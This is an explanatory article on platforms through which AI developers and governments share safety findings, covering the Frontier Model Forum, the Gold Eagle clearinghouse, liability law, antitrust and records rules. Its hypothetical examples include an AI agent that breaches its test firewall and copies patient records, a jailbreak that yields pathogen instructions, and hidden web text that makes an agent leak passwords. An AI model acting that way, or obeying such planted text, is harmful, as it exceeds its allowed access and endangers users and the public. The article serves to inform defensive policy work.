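# Public-private platforms for sharing AI safety knowledge and best practices

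## What public-private safety-sharing platforms are

A public-private platform for sharing AI safety knowledge is a standing arrangement, with members, rules and a host, through which companies and public bodies exchange knowledge about the dangers of AI models and ways to reduce them. Participation is usually voluntary. The knowledge ranges from a single sentence that defeats a model's safeguards to a full method of testing for dangerous abilities. Most of it comes from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because they work with each model before anyone else and watch how people attack it afterwards.

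Suppose testers at one such company find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. This one leads the model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The testers think it probably works on rival models too, because rival developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse by similar methods. The company can repair its own model, but it also has to decide who else it should tell and through what channel.

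When someone finds a way past one developer's AI safeguards, rival developers need to know so that they can repair their own. Businesses that use the models may also need to know. *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (Axios, 2025) notes that hackers could get into any company that runs an AI model in its own applications and fails to patch a newly discovered flaw. Officials who watch for biological attacks would also want to know. The general public has an interest in how well safeguards hold, but a public post would give attackers the method before other developers had fixed the flaw. Specialists call this an information hazard, meaning harm that could result from true information becoming widely known.

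No single American channel clearly reaches all of these people. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023, runs a confidential sharing agreement that covers jailbreaks, but only among its six member firms, which do not include Elon Musk's xAI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a route for reporting attacks on AI systems, but its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment. The jailbreak is a security flaw, but it threatens the kind of harm that the playbook excludes.

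Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse, a central office that receives reports from many sources, removes duplicates, checks them and passes them on. The presidential order behind it, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs it to find "software vulnerabilities" and distribute patches. The order does not define that term, so it is unclear whether it covers prompts that get a model to act against its training.

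The company could also contact CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models and was until recently called CAISI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from the centre's parent institute, NIST, describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and best practice. The release describes tests of each developer's models and feedback among government experts, but no way for one developer's finding to reach another. The company would therefore have to make several disclosures under different rules, and it might well make none.

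### The parts of a platform

Unlike a phone call or a conference, a platform shares information under arrangements made in advance. It has seven parts. The host runs the platform and keeps its records. The members may submit information, receive it, or both. The scope is the set of subjects the platform covers. Intake is how submissions arrive. Protection is the set of legal and technical rules that govern who may see a submission, what they may use it for, and how the host keeps it from leaking. Analysis means checking submissions, merging duplicates and ranking the rest by urgency. Output is what members, and sometimes outsiders, receive from the platform.

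These parts can start operating at different times. When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, it said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it and engineers from industry and government sort the submissions together, but administrators were still building a way to send findings out without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not yet said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials would not name the participating companies.

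By contrast, anyone can look up the members and scope of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but almost nobody outside it can see the analysis. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how members implement and use the agreement. A few months later, the FMF's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these had helped firms make their models safer. It gave no counts or examples, so for now the claim rests on the FMF's own account.

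In its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026), the Frontier Model Forum argues that a platform with a vague scope can bury participants in material they cannot use. It can also leave important material undelivered because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. The pathogen jailbreak is an example of the second problem at both CISA and Gold Eagle.

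Platforms share several kinds of information, which need different handling. One kind is information about threats and flaws, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data, signs that a group is trying to steal a model, and newly discovered abilities that could do large-scale harm. This information is urgent, specific and dangerous in the wrong hands, so it should go quickly to a few people.

Precursors are near misses and warning signs that caused no serious harm but show how harm could occur. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might try to reach a machine outside its test environment, and a firewall might stop it. Engineers can learn little from one such event. Twenty similar events at five companies could point to a fault that all five share, but only if a host has kept and compared the records.

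Best practices are methods that have worked for testing models, guarding them, and deciding when to stop. They can usually be published with little loss, and they are more useful when widely read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page offers free public briefs on best practices, including one on security for AI agents and one on checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Some of this work still involves confidential or sensitive material. The Forum drew on its members' confidential exchanges to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a student and an attacker might both ask, and it considers some of the tools that come out of this work too sensitive to release.

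### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Forum's brief separates them along four lines:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
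| Direction | Many ways, among all participants | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Of the four lines, the trigger is the most dependable for telling sharing from reporting in hard cases, because a report begins with an event that meets a definition and sharing needs no event. Government involvement does not settle the matter, since a developer that briefs an agency on early results from its red team, the staff who attack its own models on purpose, is sharing. Neither does legal compulsion, since the Forum allows that some incident reports are voluntary. Response differs from both because it consists of containing damage,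 and messages only support that work. An authority can receive a perfect report and have nobody able to act on it, which is why the Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond.

The Forum has a stake in where these lines are drawn. Its members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, and a narrow definition of "incident" would spare them work and exposure. Two days after the brief, it presented the same scheme at NIST's workshop (2026) and said that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its advice on how broad a reporting duty should be deserves more caution than its vocabulary, which has some outside support. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by Wiley Rein lawyers who have no seat at the Forum, draws a similar line for Gold Eagle. It separates sending a flaw to the clearinghouse from reporting an active incident,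 and says a company under attack should still use the existing reporting channels.

The scheme is harder to apply when an event classed as a near miss turns out to have caused harm, because it is then unclear whether the event is a matter for sharing or for reporting. Suppose the test agent in the earlier example gets through the firewall in March for a few seconds before engineers cut the connection. They find no damage, class the event as a near miss and describe it to the other members of a sharing platform. In May a hospital discovers that the agent copied patient records in those seconds, and the event now meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.

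The same event can fall into more than one category, because the scheme classifies communications rather than events. The March message still counts as sharing. In May the company owes the authority a separate report, with its own deadline and contents. Its engineers also help the hospital trace the copied records, which counts as response. The March message did not create the duty to report and does not fulfill it.

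The overlap causes several problems. The March message shows what the company knew and when, so a regulator might argue that the reporting deadline started then. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the statute. The other members now know about a reportable incident and may be unsure whether they are allowed, or required, to talk about it. The two accounts may also differ, because the engineers wrote one of them before they understood what had happened. The Forum has a related complaint about reporting deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is finished. A cautious company lawyer who foresees these problems in March will advise the company not to share anything.

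This is why the Forum warns that platforms should not "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". If taking part exposes a company to such obligations, the company will limit what it says. The advice is sound if it means only that sharing should create no new duty. But the wording could also mean that an event no longer needs reporting once a company has shared it in confidence. That would be a bad rule, because a company could then avoid reporting an incident by telling its rivals about it.

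### What "public-private" covers

In the simplest arrangement, a government hosts the platform and companies join. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes Gold Eagle this way, calling it a "public-private clearinghouse" whose industry partners take part voluntarily. An industry body can also host, with officials among those who receive the findings. Cybersecurity has long had information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), whose members, usually from one industry, pool information about security threats. Many ISACs also exchange warnings with government agencies. A mixed board goes further by having officials and company representatives jointly decide what the platform collects and who sees it. Gold Eagle has engineers from both sides working on a joint team, but that does not by itself give industry a say in the rules.

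A company may worry that information it shares on a government-hosted platform will reach a regulator. An industry host reduces that worry, but officials then learn only what the members decide to pass on.

Several bodies described as public-private have no government member, including the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Meserole (2026), its executive director, described it to a congressional subcommittee in June as an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The "public" in the label refers to its mandate. In the founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly committed to building secure ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. Almost three years later, in the May brief, the Forum still listed sharing with government partners as something to explore.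 The Partnership on AI, an older non-profit, likewise draws its partners from companies, universities and civil-society groups. Strictly speaking, these are private platforms with a public purpose, so readers who see a platform called "public-private" should check whether any public body actually receives anything from it.

### Chronology

Large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss responsible practice across the field. Platforms aimed at the most capable models came later. Four companies launched the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined afterwards. Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes that November. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips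 "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Channels for specific flaws in AI systems took longer. CISA published its playbook on 14 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum announced its members' agreement on 28 March 2025, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page, about twenty months after its founders had promised something similar. President Trump ordered the federal clearinghouse on 2 June 2026, and Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, less than five months ago.

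## Why rival developers share or withhold, and what the law protects

A developer that shares a flaw it has found takes on work and risk, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals. Engineers have to write the flaw up so that outsiders can reproduce it, and lawyers have to review the write-up before it leaves the company. Rivals learn something about how the developer tests its models, and a plaintiff may later obtain the document. The company might share anyway if it expects enough useful warnings in return.

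### A model with six firms

Suppose six firms belong to a sharing platform, and every three months each firm finds one flaw that affects all six. Sharing a flaw costs the finder 2 units of money, and each of the other five firms gains 1 unit by learning about it. If everyone shares, each firm gains 5 from the others' reports and spends 2 on its own, for a net gain of 3. If nobody shares, each firm gets 0.

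A firm that withholds while the others share still gets the full benefit of 5. Whatever the others do, it saves 2 by withholding. So if the six firms dealt with each other only once, none would share, and all would be worse off than if they all had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can rescue the arrangement. Suppose the members notice at once when a firm withholds, and expel it for good. The withholder collects 5 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while a firm that shares collects 3 in every period. To compare these, let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on the next period's gains relative to this period's. With d = 0.9, a gain of 10 in three months' time counts as 9 today. A steady 3 per period is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Sharing holds when

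3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, that is, when d ≥ 0.4.

Most companies care about the next quarter more than that. But the chance that the platform closes, or that the firm stops needing it, also lowers d, the weight a firm gives to future exchanges. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals by next year will put little weight on what they could tell it then.

The shakiest assumption is that withholding comes to light at once. Nobody outside a company knows what its testers found last month. Its rivals might get a hint if its model quietly stopped falling for a jailbreak weeks before anyone reported the jailbreak, but they could easily miss it. So let q be the probability that the others detect a withholder in any one period. The withholder gets 5 now and, if it escapes detection, faces the same prospect next period. The value V of withholding therefore satisfies V = 5 + d(1 − q)V, which gives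 V = 5/(1 − d(1 − q)). Sharing is at least as good as withholding when

q ≥ 2(1 − d)/(3d).

Members need to catch a withholder in only about 7% of periods when d = 0.9, but in 67% when d = 0.5. The higher rate is hard to imagine when the evidence is inside the withholder's offices.

The cost of sharing matters as much as patience does. The table repeats the calculation for other costs and leaves everything else unchanged.

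| Cost of sharing one flaw | Lowest d that sustains sharing if detection is certain | Detection rate needed at d = 0.9 | Detection rate needed at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 44% | No rate is enough |
| 5 | None | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

If a report costs 5, a firm spends as much on its own as it gains from everyone else's, and sharing ends. A larger membership helps. A seventh firm would raise each member's gain to 6, which would lower the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.33 when a report costs 2. With only three firms, each would gain 2, spend 2 and have no reason to take part.

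A platform can therefore reduce the burden of sharing or make withholding easier to detect. The burden consists of engineering time, which no statute will reduce much, and legal risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers embed independent evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to their internal systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. As a side effect, this would make detection more likely, because the evaluators would see what a company's tests had found, though they could expose withholding only if their contracts allowed disclosure.

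### What the model leaves out

Unlike the six firms in the example, real developers are not identical. A developer with a much larger testing team might find three flaws a period, lose 6 by sharing them and gain 5 in return. It would do better to stay out, or to share only its least interesting findings. The firm with the most to teach therefore has the weakest reason to join, unless the platform gives it something else, such as influence over common standards or early warnings from government.

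The model also leaves out competition on safety. A developer that sells its AI model to banks as the safest on the market loses part of that advantage when it helps a rival fix the same flaw, which gives it another reason not to share. But helping a rival can also protect the developer. If one company's AI model helps somebody make a weapon, customers and legislators may turn against the whole industry, including companies that had fixed the flaw.

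When firms decide whether to share, they don't count the effects on outsiders. Suppose that when a firm shares a flaw it has found, it loses 5, the other firms gain 5 in total, and the public avoids harm worth 50. The firms will not share, because together they gain nothing. Punishing a withholder by expelling it also ignores outsiders. The remaining members lose nothing, since the company gave them nothing, but its users are left exposed to every flaw the others later discover.

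Economists studied the same problem in computer security well before frontier AI. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) found that a firm that learns from others can reach a given level of security more cheaply, but is also tempted to cut its own spending and rely on theirs. They concluded that sharing needs its own incentives to deliver its full benefit. In the six-firm example, every company finds one flaw per period whether or not the firms share, but by their reasoning that number could fall as each firm came to rely on the others' testers.

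Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled competing firms that choose prices, security spending and how much to share, and reached a more hopeful result. In their model, spending and sharing reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes. That condition fits frontier models, which many customers can swap easily. Both papers are theoretical, and their results differ depending on whether a rival's finding replaces a firm's own work or makes it more productive. For AI, this probably depends on the finding. A new jailbreak gives testers a starting point for dozens of variations, whereas a finance department may see a rival's finished study of whether a model can help build a weapon and decide that a second study is unnecessary.

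### Liability and the 2015 Act

On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which lists insufficient data sharing among the main obstacles to using AI in cyber defence. The experts GAO consulted blamed uncertainty over liability for much of the reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

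The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015", not to be confused with CISA, the agency). The Act lets private companies share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a company that shares under the Act is protected from liability and antitrust claims, and federal and state disclosure laws can't be used to make the information public. The company must first remove personal information, which is extra work for an AI developer because its evidence of an attack is often a user's conversation with the model.

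According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, regulators also cannot use shared information against companies in regulatory proceedings. It adds that protection from lawsuits is strongest for information shared through designated Department of Homeland Security channels.

That shield covers lawsuits over the act of sharing, not over the flaw itself. The hospital in the earlier example cannot sue the developer for warning rival developers about the agent that copied its patient records, but it can still sue the developer for failing to contain the agent.

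### Whether a jailbreak counts

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so a developer needs to know whether its finding qualifies as either. The Act defines an indicator to include information that describes a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. Security here means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and the data on them.

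Some AI findings fit easily within what the law protects. For example, hiding text in a web page to make an AI agent send out its user's passwords is a method of stealing data from a computer system, and it hardly matters that the system contains a language model. A description of poisoned training data also fits fairly well, because the poison damages the model's integrity.

The pathogen jailbreak is a harder case. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the model's refusal is a security control and that the prompt defeats it. But the refusal exists to protect the public from the answer, and nobody has stolen data or shut down a system. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, and an opponent would say that a customer who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has done only that. The developer's argument is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would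 not advise the company to rely on it.

Dangerous capabilities fit the Act's definition worst. When a developer's own testers find that a new model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, there is no attacker and no broken control. The danger comes from the model working as built. Automated Indicator Sharing, the federal programme that carries out the Act, uses a working definition with the same bias. The Congressional Research Service quotes it as covering a "technical artifact or observable" that points to an attack or a compromise, so it doesn't cover what a model is able to do.

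Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence about cyber threats. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and GAO's experts said that its age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

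The House of Representatives has passed a defence policy bill that would partly address the problem. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defining AI would not by itself settle hard cases like the pathogen jailbreak, where the doubt is over what counts as a threat. Congress would have to say that information about dangerous outputs and abilities qualifies even when no computer system is under attack. This gap already matters because the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyber ones, as Meserole told Congress.

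Flaws that an AI model finds in ordinary software fit the Act's definitions most easily, but how well the Act protects a company that reports them may depend on where the report goes. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm articles, say that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Act gives its strongest protection to reports sent through Homeland Security channels. CISA is part of that department but the Treasury is not, so a company should find out which agency's channel its report will go through. The lawyers advise participants to check whether the Act covers what they plan to do and, if it may not, to look for protection in the clearinghouse's contract terms.

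### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived the Act on 12 November and extended it through 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until 3 February, when an appropriations act extended it to 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December before it could lapse a third time, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the protections are in force but will expire within days unless Congress acts again.

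It is not entirely clear whether the Act protects companies that shared information during the gaps. Bureaucracy Times, relying on CISA's guidance, lists both gaps as periods without the protections. But Brown, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, describes the renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. If she is right, a company can invoke the Act in a suit over information it shared in October 2025. Retroactive protection would not have changed the decision of a company whose lawyers advised against sharing that month because they could not know what Congress would do in February.

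A longer renewal has support in both parties but is stuck in the Senate. Paul will accept one only if it bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters, who is retiring, has sponsored a ten-year extension without that restriction. The 35 business associations that wrote to Congress on 1 November want negotiators to keep the House's Section 1706 in the final defence bill. In late November, the Senate had still not passed its own version of the bill.

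By one account, the uncertainty has changed sharing less than predicted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned at the first lapse that sharing "may be chilled", and the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that the market for some security services could collapse. *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) had argued before the lapse that a failure to renew would be a considerable blow. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that had not yet started to share or were thinking of doing more. He had also noticed fewer alerts from the agency CISA, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money.

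This is one informed man's impression, and he had a motive to report damage because he had argued for renewal. His impression does fit the six-firm example. Companies already in a platform have paid to set it up and would lose years of warnings by leaving, so a few weeks of extra legal risk will not drive them out. A company deciding whether to join has no such stake, and the legal protection may expire before it joins. Frontier developers and the platforms built for them are mostly still at this earlier stage. The repeated short extensions could therefore hurt AI sharing more than they have hurt cybersecurity, although nobody has measured either effect.

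Congress could also make sharing compulsory instead of relying on incentives. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring it of companies that collect a great deal of threat information, such as cloud providers. In the model, a fine would make withholding expensive only if someone could tell that a company had withheld, which is the same detection problem as before.

### Antitrust

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. They judge an exchange of information by its likely effects, especially whether it would help the companies compete less. Sharing a list of jailbreaks reveals nothing about what competitors will charge, but sharing planned models and their release dates would help a rival judge how hard it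 needs to work.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed exchanges of technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished that material from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. The statement is useful guidance for sharing information about AI flaws, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or on when to release a model.

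In September 2026, industry leaders disagreed on whether this is enough. In the essay that also proposed embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days after the essay appeared, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

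Both men could be right, because they were talking about slightly different conduct. Lehane described companies helping each other on safety, as airlines do. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together. Holland & Knight warn that a plaintiff could describe such a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. They add that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens antitrust rules for joint research, would only partly protect the agreement. Much of the argument over exemptions is about pacing, and resolving it would not decide whether two companies may tell each other about a jailbreak.

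Officials did little to encourage the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, not an official position, and worried that established firms would shut out new ones. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, sounded friendlier. He pointed to the 2014 statement and said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The Department has reportedly considered updating its guidance. A company can also ask the Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, a procedure known as business review.

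Critics outside government were more suspicious. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before Woodward, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The companies have not helped their case by asking for different things. Amodei called for a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordination on the rollout of new capabilities needs special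 protection.

Kanter's argument is persuasive for jailbreaks, but it understates the value of a written exemption. An agency's statement of its intentions does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue under the same statute and claim triple damages. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, notes that one such suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development. A company might win such a case easily and still spend years and a great deal of money on it, and its lawyers will consider that risk when someone proposes a call with a rival's safety team.

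Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption that would cover sharing but not pacing. It would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The pathogen jailbreak would plainly qualify, whereas it is unclear whether the 2015 Act covers it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Its future depends on a bill that the Senate has not passed. The exemption would apply only to antitrust, so companies would still need the 2015 Act or something like it for protection against other lawsuits and against disclosure.

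Taken together, the 2015 Act and the 2014 statement leave developers in roughly this position:

| What a developer shares with rivals | Cover under the 2015 Act | Antitrust risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in ordinary software | Likely | Low |
| Hidden text that makes an AI agent leak passwords | Likely | Low |
| A jailbreak that produces pathogen instructions | Arguable | Low |
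| Test results showing a new dangerous ability | Unlikely | Moderate if they reveal an unreleased product |
| A release date, or a promise to delay a release | None | High |

Test results need the most care. A developer that warns its rivals about a model still in training gives them the kind of early notice that helps safety most, but it also reveals what it will soon be able to sell. It can reduce this risk by describing the ability and the test, leaving out the product, schedule and customers, and letting each company decide alone how to respond. A neutral host can remove any commercial details before anyone else reads the report.

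Antitrust law also affects the punishment that the six-firm example relies on. If large competitors together control safety information that a smaller firm needs, and they expel that firm or refuse to admit it, it may complain of a boycott. Mondaq's article advises companies to set rules for participation and to consider whom their collaboration shuts out. A platform that wants to expel members for withholding should therefore write down the grounds and procedure in advance. Its rules will have to define withholding, which is hard to prove.

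### Public records

When a developer sends a finding to a federal agency, others may be able to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request federal records, including journalists, competitors and front companies for hostile governments. The 2015 Act exempts the information it covers from disclosure, but that may not include information about dangerous capabilities. Without that protection, the company must rely on FOIA's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

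The leading case on voluntary submissions, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), arose from a safety-sharing arrangement. A campaign group wanted reports on incidents at nuclear plants. The industry's own safety body had written the reports and given them to the Commission on condition that it keep them private. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Commission, holding that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court reasoned partly that if it ordered the reports released, the industry could stop sharing them and the Commission would know less.

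The Supreme Court loosened the test further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much food-stamp money each shop took in. Lower courts had long protected information that companies had to submit only if there was proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether this assurance is required.

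A developer that voluntarily sends a jailbreak to CAISSI would have a good claim to protection under both rulings. It should get a written promise of confidentiality first, because the Supreme Court did not say what happens without one. It should also be consistent about what it publishes. Developers publish some safety findings when they release a model, so an opponent could argue that they do not customarily keep such findings private. The developer could answer that it publishes general results but withholds working attacks, which will be easier to argue if it has always done so.

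Even a strong FOIA exemption leaves gaps. FOIA governs only federal agencies, so a finding that reaches a state government falls under that state's records law, whereas the 2015 Act blocks disclosure at both the federal and state levels. A FOIA exemption also does not stop the agency holding the record from passing it to a regulator, or a court from ordering a company to produce the finding in a lawsuit. Federal law protects some medical safety reports from such orders, but no equivalent privilege covers AI safety findings in general.

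In June 2026 testimony, Meserole asked the government to explain how it treats sensitive information that companies provide voluntarily, including when the public could obtain it. He also asked for guidance on what companies may share with each other under antitrust and export control law. Under export rules, a detailed account of a model's abilities may count as controlled technology if it goes to a foreign company or to a foreign employee of an American one. His organisation has a policy against lobbying, and he did not propose a statute. An agency could meet most of his request with a few pages of guidance on which disclosure exemption it will rely on, what confidentiality it will promise and with whom it will share the information.

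### Meetings with officials

Officials and companies also share knowledge in meetings, which are subject to different legal rules from documents. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the government, seeking collective advice, sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders. Such a group must generally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available, which discourages companies from describing unpatched flaws.

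For almost two decades, representatives of power companies, banks, hospitals and other essential industries could discuss threats with officials in private and give them joint advice through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security had exempted from the 1972 Act. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still send indicators under the 2015 Act, which was then in force, but they had lost the usual legal basis for meeting with officials as a group.

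CIPAC's successor is called ANCHOR-CI, and it is unclear whether frontier developers have a place in it. CIPAC followed the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which does not include AI development as its own sector. A company that also runs cloud services can join through the information technology sector, but one that only builds models may have a weaker claim.

A platform can avoid much of the difficulty through how it organizes its work. When one developer briefs an agency about one flaw, it is supplying facts, which the 1972 Act does not cover. The same is true when a clearinghouse takes in reports from twenty companies separately. The risk arises when the companies meet with officials as a group and recommend what the government should do, such as which flaws to prioritize or what a safety standard should contain. A mixed board of officials and companies carries the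 most risk and most needs an exemption like the one CIPAC had.

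## Industry-run bodies and the Frontier Model Forum

If companies run a sharing platform by themselves, the rules on meetings with officials barely apply to it, because no agency sets up the group or asks for its collective advice. The companies then decide what officials learn. The main platform of this kind for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

### Who runs the Forum

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member. Most work on policy, including Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security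 policy. A 2024 version of *Our mission* also promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the field, but the current version doesn't mention one.

To join, a company needs a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company almost a year behind the leaders can still qualify. The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also required applicants to publish how they assess and reduce risks, and to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. Members had to support the Forum financially for at least three years. That commitment probably helps sharing, because a firm that expects more rounds of sharing has more to lose by withholding. In the earlier example of six firms that each find one flaw every three months, three years is twelve rounds.

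Many serious developers do not belong to the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Six of them are not members: xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. No Chinese developer is a member either. A jailbreak that works on members' models may well work on non-members' models too, but non-members have no right to a warning.

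The tax code lets a 501(c)(6) body lobby, so the Frontier Model Forum's rule against lobbying is its own choice. How much the rule excludes depends on how lobbying is defined. When the Forum was founded, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The Forum lists five formal comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, all of which might count as lobbying under Fagan's definition.

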